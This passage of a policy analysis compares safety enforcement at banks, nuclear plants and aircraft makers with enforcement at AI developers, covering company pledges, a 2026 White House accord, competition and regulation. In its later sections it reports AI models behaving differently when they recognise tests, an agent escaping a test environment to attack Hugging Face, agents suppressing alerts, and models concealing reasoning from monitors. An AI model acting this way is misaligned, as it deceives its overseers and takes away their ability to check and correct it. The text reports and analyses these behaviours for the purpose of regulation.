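| Boeing's delegated certification | Boeing employees | The FAA, if Boeing tells it | The FAA |

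The FAA also had the power to stop work but certified the 737 MAX anyway, so that power can't be the whole difference. The FAA lacked a source of information that didn't depend on Boeing. The NRC had its own inspectors stationed at nuclear plants, and INPO's teams answered to the industry as a whole, which would suffer if one plant failed. King and Lenox similarly suggest that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders".

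But the nuclear industry also had other advantages. King and Lenox, citing Rees, note that it had fewer companies than the chemical industry and that regulation reduced competition among them. A power company with a local monopoly could usually recover much of its safety spending from customers, and it didn't lose them to a competitor when a reactor closed for repairs. Any of these conditions might have been enough for INPO to work without outside inspectors, or necessary for the inspectors to succeed. Three industries are too few to tell these explanations apart.

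Antitrust law can also prevent companies from copying INPO's pressure on its members. King and Lenox point out that it often restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. For instance, AI developers that agreed to cut off a careless competitor's computing power might be accused of conspiring to limit competition.

### How well AI companies kept their first pledges

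The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had even less oversight than Responsible Care, because nobody had to collect reports on whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point for each question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described.

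The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

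Some high scores are weak evidence of compliance. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that didn't make such models got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

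The scores measure only what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security might publish nothing about it, and most of the commitments didn't require publication. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the answers before discussing the rest, which suggests that much of the pledges' wording was open to interpretation.

The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Responsible Care's members, by contrast, were dirtier than the companies outside it. But the forum's members include the largest AI developers, which had more safety staff and more reason to publish, so their higher scores may not be due to the pledges. To find the effect of a pledge, researchers would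 need to know what the companies were doing before they signed, as King and Lenox did for chemical plants.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check because the companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted twelve companies with a framework that met its definition, which implies that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. Mistral, the leading French developer, was among the eight.

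xAI met the deadline with only a draft framework, released just before the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months but took about six. Google had a framework but released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a full safety report, which it published some weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the company said it was keeping them.

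The most demanding promise companies made in Seoul was that they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its general pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with that promise. The company could answer that the Seoul text lets each signatory set its thresholds and revise its framework. No government or industry body is responsible for deciding whether Anthropic broke the promise.

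### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the term Trump now prefers for artificial intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The two-page accord commits the companies to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as intended) during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into systems they shouldn't enter. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure managers fix the problems.

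Covering training improves on promises that begin with a model's release, because the most serious incidents of 2026 happened in internal tests. The board committee is also meant to hear directly from the auditor, which at OpenAI could make the safety committee less dependent on what managers choose to pass on.

But the companies appear to keep control of the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. If each company also picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system, except that here no regulator is entitled to the auditor's report.

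The accord has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He also said he would name someone to oversee it, and on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". An overseer could embarrass a company that ignored the accord, but would need separate legal authority to demand the company's records or stop a test.

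In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, companies police themselves to avoid something worse. The accord, as quoted by IANS, says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. That is a very mild threat, and Trump has pushed back on calls for new safety rules. For now, the companies have more to fear from the FTC's subpoenas, California's lawsuit and the European Commission, none of which depends on the accord.

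Anthropic and OpenAI have since made agreements with outside evaluators that fit the accord's terms. But before signing the accord, both had already promised to give evaluators access, and OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee. The accord may therefore require more change from the other four companies than from these two. This would be easier to judge if all six reported what they had changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish such a report six months after making a commitment, which for the accord would be the end of March 2027.

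## How AI developers differ from banks, power plants and aircraft makers

Most of the evidence on these enforcement tools comes from older industries, where regulators could usually measure the danger, step in before it reached the public, hold competitors to the same rules and count on managers to control their own operations. These conditions hold less well for AI developers. Some of the gaps only weaken a tool, and an enforcer can make up for them with a larger fine or more inspectors, but others prevent the tool from working at all.

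| Condition | Banks | Nuclear plants | Aircraft makers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of danger | Capital ratios | Estimated chance of core damage | Failures per flight hour | None yet |
| When the danger to the public begins | After licensing | After licensing | Mostly after certification | Possibly during training or internal tests |
| Competition | Strong, under shared rules | Weak | Strong, under shared rules | Strong, with few shared rules |
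| What governments need from them | Credit | Electricity | Exports and defense equipment | Tax revenue, defense software and technical expertise |
| Managers' control of the work | High | High | High | Falling as AI systems do more |

### Measuring the danger

A bank's capital ratio gives late warning of trouble, but all banks calculate it from accounts kept under common rules. Gallagher points out that an expert nonprofit writes American accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so companies don't write the rules for their own audits. Aircraft makers also have a common target, under which a failure that would bring down an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers estimate the rate from long experience with similar parts, but nobody has such figures for the ways an AI model can go wrong.

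Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law covers four kinds of severe risk, and that two of them, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), have no accepted measurement. Even simpler terms can take years to define. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

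OpenAI wants to base industry-wide thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Roughly, a model has a perplexity of 8 if it gives the piece of text that comes next an average probability of one in eight. The score depends on how a company cuts up the text. Suppose one company cuts a passage into 100 pieces and its model scores 8. If a rival's model predicts the whole passage equally well but the rival cuts it into 150 pieces, that model scores 4, which looks much better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that laboratories calculate the figure differently, which makes comparison hard, as UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports.

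A regulator could fix that problem by choosing the passage and scoring every model per character. But perplexity would still measure only a model's ability. A capital ratio compares a bank's capital with its risks, and perplexity leaves out an AI model's equivalent of capital, which would be its safeguards.

Capability tests can also no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one once both answer nearly every question correctly. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

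Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognizes 90 percent of tests and follows the rules in all of those. Testers who run 100 tests have a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, compared with over 99 percent if the model couldn't recognize tests.

Volkswagen cheated in much the same way, selling about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls while they lasted. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, and monitoring AI models in ordinary use could similarly catch some of what tests miss. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software, so prosecutors had people to charge, whereas an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone at its developer intending it.

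Automatic triggers like those for failing banks won't work for AI developers yet, because they need a number that the company can't dispute, and no agreed measure exists. Other tools depend less on such a measure. A regulator can require a report whenever an AI agent escapes a test environment, and a court can punish a false statement, without measuring how capable the model is. An agreed measure may also come later. American bank regulators judged capital case by case until 1981, when they first set numerical minimums.

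### Danger before release

A nuclear operator can't load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed the plant, and an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. Test pilots fly uncertified aircraft, but a crash during a test flight endangers few people. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a regulator's power to block releases could not have prevented it.

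Blocking a release may also leave much of the danger in place. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarizes an Axios report. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The model could still escape or help to build a more dangerous successor, and outsiders would see less of it than if customers were using it.

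The obvious remedy is to require checks earlier. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, outlines a federal law that would do this. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

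If a developer trains a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves 106 days in which the latest model can speed up work on its successor, and a 90-day wait leaves 30. The rule is easier to apply than a danger threshold because it depends mostly on dates, though someone still has to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered.

Safety work would be partly exempt, and that exemption could be hard to police. An engineer who uses the new model to improve a training environment may make the successor safer, more capable or both. An inspector would have to understand the work to tell which.

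The nuclear industry offers a precedent for early approval. Under the traditional US system, a utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. A regulator could treat a large training run similarly, because it takes thousands of chips and often months of work. Internal use is harder to supervise because it looks like ordinary office work from outside. Authority over releases alone does nothing to prevent harm inside the company, but it could work if extended to training and internal use.

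### Competitors who don't wait

A developer that keeps a costly commitment may fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two developers can each test carefully or rush. If both are careful, each earns 3, and if both rush, each earns 2. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each developer earns 1 more by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush, although each would earn more if both were careful.

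OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic said it dropped its general pledge to pause because of competition. In his November essay, Amodei said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

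Investors may add to the pressure. Gallagher cites Hermle and Leicht's argument that investors who fund billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. The first market test doesn't support this. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News. However, a broker recommended the stock and an index provider added it to an index that same day, which may explain the rise, and the delay was short, at six weeks.

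Amodei also argues that competition can push companies toward safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and it concerns practices that help with hiring. The same pressure is less likely to work for a practice that would make a rival lose its lead.

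A better reply to the competition argument is that a law can bind all the rivals at once. In the example, both developers do better by taking care if the expected penalty for rushing is more than 1. But if a court restrains only one of them, the other can earn 4 by rushing, and the dangerous work moves to that developer. California's suit against OpenAI has this weakness, as does any contract with a single developer.

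Bank regulators faced the same problem in the 1980s, when American and British banks complained that Japanese rivals could hold less capital. The two countries' governments were able to start the process on their own by agreeing on a common standard in January 1987. Because they controlled access to New York and London, the agreement put pressure on foreign banks that wanted to operate there. Japan and the other leading financial countries accepted a version of the standard in the Basel Accord of 1988.

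### The developers' calls for common rules

AI developers have now asked for something similar. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, that they then coordinate within democratic countries, and that governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. On November 30, he added an outline for a law, and OpenAI proposed shared limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article.

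The two companies' proposals differ most on enforcement. OpenAI's leaves the question open, while Amodei would let the government block a training run or a release. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

Coordinating without a law is legally risky. On September 18, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which the suit calls SpaceXAI), claiming that their leaders' public support for Amodei's first essay amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

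Lawyers distinguish between cooperating on safety and agreeing to produce less. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks companies can lawfully run joint safety tests and share information about threats, but that a pact to slow innovation would be hard to defend. A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

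David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he has not defined that threshold, so it is too early to tell whether Sacks is right. Another reason for suspicion, reported by UA.News, is a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. When the draft became public in October, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, partly over whether it would override state laws. Amodei has since written that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to escape regulation.

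The companies have given up little by calling for common rules. Ya Libnan notes that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Such an essay doesn't show whether a developer sincerely wants common rules, since one that expects Congress to do nothing could publish it too.

### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, according to Freedom Bunker. If a waiting period delayed each new American model by 90 days but did not delay Chinese models, two such delays would use up a six-month lead and four a 12-month lead.

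The actual loss would probably be smaller. The waiting period restricts only one use of a new model, so the company could still sell and study it. To the extent that Chinese companies train on the output of American models, they may also learn less when American companies slow down. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to protect the American lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and by blocking Chinese access to foreign data centers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says the United States has even more room to slow down than Amodei thinks it has.

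An agreement with China would remove the limit on how long American developers could wait, but each side would need to know that the other was complying. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei warns of secret non-compliance. Without an agreement, foreign competition makes a delay of several years hard to sustain. Competition is a much weaker argument against a wait of weeks or months, and no argument against punishing a company for lying about its tests.

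### Governments that need the developers

Governments have long hesitated to punish companies they depend on. In 2013, US Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks were so large that they were hard to prosecute, because criminal charges could hurt the economy. Boeing's defense work may have helped it avoid a conviction. It is also hard to close a power plant that a region relies on.

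AI developers matter to governments as taxpayers, suppliers and competitors of foreign companies. Anthropic argues in an essay about the rivalry with China that democracies must lead in AI. An official who accepts this has a reason to avoid slowing any American developer, including Anthropic.

Governments also depend on the developers for technical knowledge. Khan observes that OpenAI's federal proposal treats the leading companies as "indispensable partners rather than regulated parties". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would test their models, would develop its methods with them. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for the center. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share offering, roughly 800 times that annual amount, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

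The center would need to hire people who have worked at the companies, and those people may want to go back. The report on California's SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues shows how small the field is. By the time it came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, so the state also gains expertise from these moves. Bank and aviation regulators hire from industry too, but from a larger pool of experts.

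However, a government that depends on the AI industry may not depend on any one developer. Airlines have only two main suppliers of large jets, so grounding one company's aircraft is very disruptive. When the US defense department fell out with Anthropic in February 2026, it had an agreement with OpenAI within hours. A government can therefore punish one developer more easily than it can restrain them all.

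The dispute with Anthropic also shows that the federal government is willing to hurt a leading developer, although it did so because the company insisted on restrictions that the government didn't want. State dependence affects some enforcers more than others. The European Commission has less to lose than California if a penalty slows an American company's growth, although it may fear retaliation from Washington.

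### When AI systems do the work

In older industries, people could assume that managers controlled their operations. A bank's directors can order traders to close a position, and a plant manager can shut down a reactor. At AI developers, software does a growing share of the work that safety promises cover. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker.

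These figures come from the company itself, and they measure how much code the models produce, not who decides what to build or checks the result. But if staff still write as much code as before, Claude's 80 percent share means the total has grown fivefold, and the same people have five times as much code to review.

A penalty for bad results has less effect on managers when they have less control over those results. Suppose a company is fined $1.2 billion each time an AI system escapes from a test environment. A $50 million precaution that cuts the chance of an escape from 10 percent to 2 percent is worth taking, because it saves the company $96 million in expected fines. If AI systems run so much of the work that the same precaution cuts the chance only to 8 percent, it saves $24 million and the company will skip it. In that situation, the fine should apply to a choice that managers still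 make, such as letting agents run without monitoring.

Automation also reduces the number of people who can report a breach. If four people know about a problem, instead of the 20 in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls from 64 percent to 19 percent.

However, an automated laboratory could in principle be easier to inspect than a bank, because AI agents leave records that people often don't. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could study more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, whereas a conversation between two bank traders may leave no trace. Another AI system can also search such records much faster than a human auditor.

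Inspection depends on accurate records. Daily Sabah reports that, according to Axios' sources, the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning and have given deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Since OpenAI's agents have already suppressed alerts, an inspector would need logs that the agents can't alter and evidence of what they did as well as what they wrote.

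Managers still have some control. Anthropic could delay a training run, for example. The company says it has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees will follow, according to UA.News. Amodei writes that AI can't yet build its successor without human involvement but may be able to soon, and that allowing this would be "dangerous and ill-advised".

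If managers could neither predict nor stop what their systems did, the problem would be different in kind. Threatening them with fines or dismissal would achieve nothing, and an injunction would order them to do something they couldn't. Enforcement would have to prevent the company from creating such a system from the start. This is why Amodei wants a legal speed limit. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams.

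### What makes AI developers easier to supervise

In some respects, AI developers are easier to supervise than older industries. The United States has more than 4,000 banks but, by Khan's count, only about five frontier AI developers, so a regulator could assign a permanent team to each developer. The developers also share a risk, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island, that one company's accident will turn the public against all of them.

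Training the most capable models also takes large data centers, which are hard to hide or move. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing these models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Governments can therefore restrict a developer's growth without its cooperation by controlling chip sales or access to cloud services.

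This control is much stronger over training than over use. A developer cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Khan notes that the developer then can't observe incidents, so a duty to report them doesn't work.

Share offerings give enforcers another way to hold developers to their safety claims. Under US securities law, a company is liable for a materially false statement in the registration document for its offering, even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. A claim about safety testing in that document is therefore easier to enforce than the same claim on a website. Anthropic has completed its offering, so it no longer needs approval for it, but it must now keep informing investors. OpenAI also filed for an offering in 2026.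 However, investors may have no loss to recover if breaking a safety commitment helps the company grow.

Employees of AI developers have also been unusually willing to speak. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Amodei confirmed part of the reporting six days later, according to Ya Libnan. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that Casar has said the public deserves to hear from these employees directly.

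Anonymous accounts can't prove a breach in court, and dismissals like those at OpenAI may discourage others from speaking. But such accounts can help an investigator decide where to look, which the random inspections in Gujarat could not do. They can also come in time to prevent harm. Boeing's employees told the company about undue pressure in 2016, but the public learned about it only after two aircraft had crashed.
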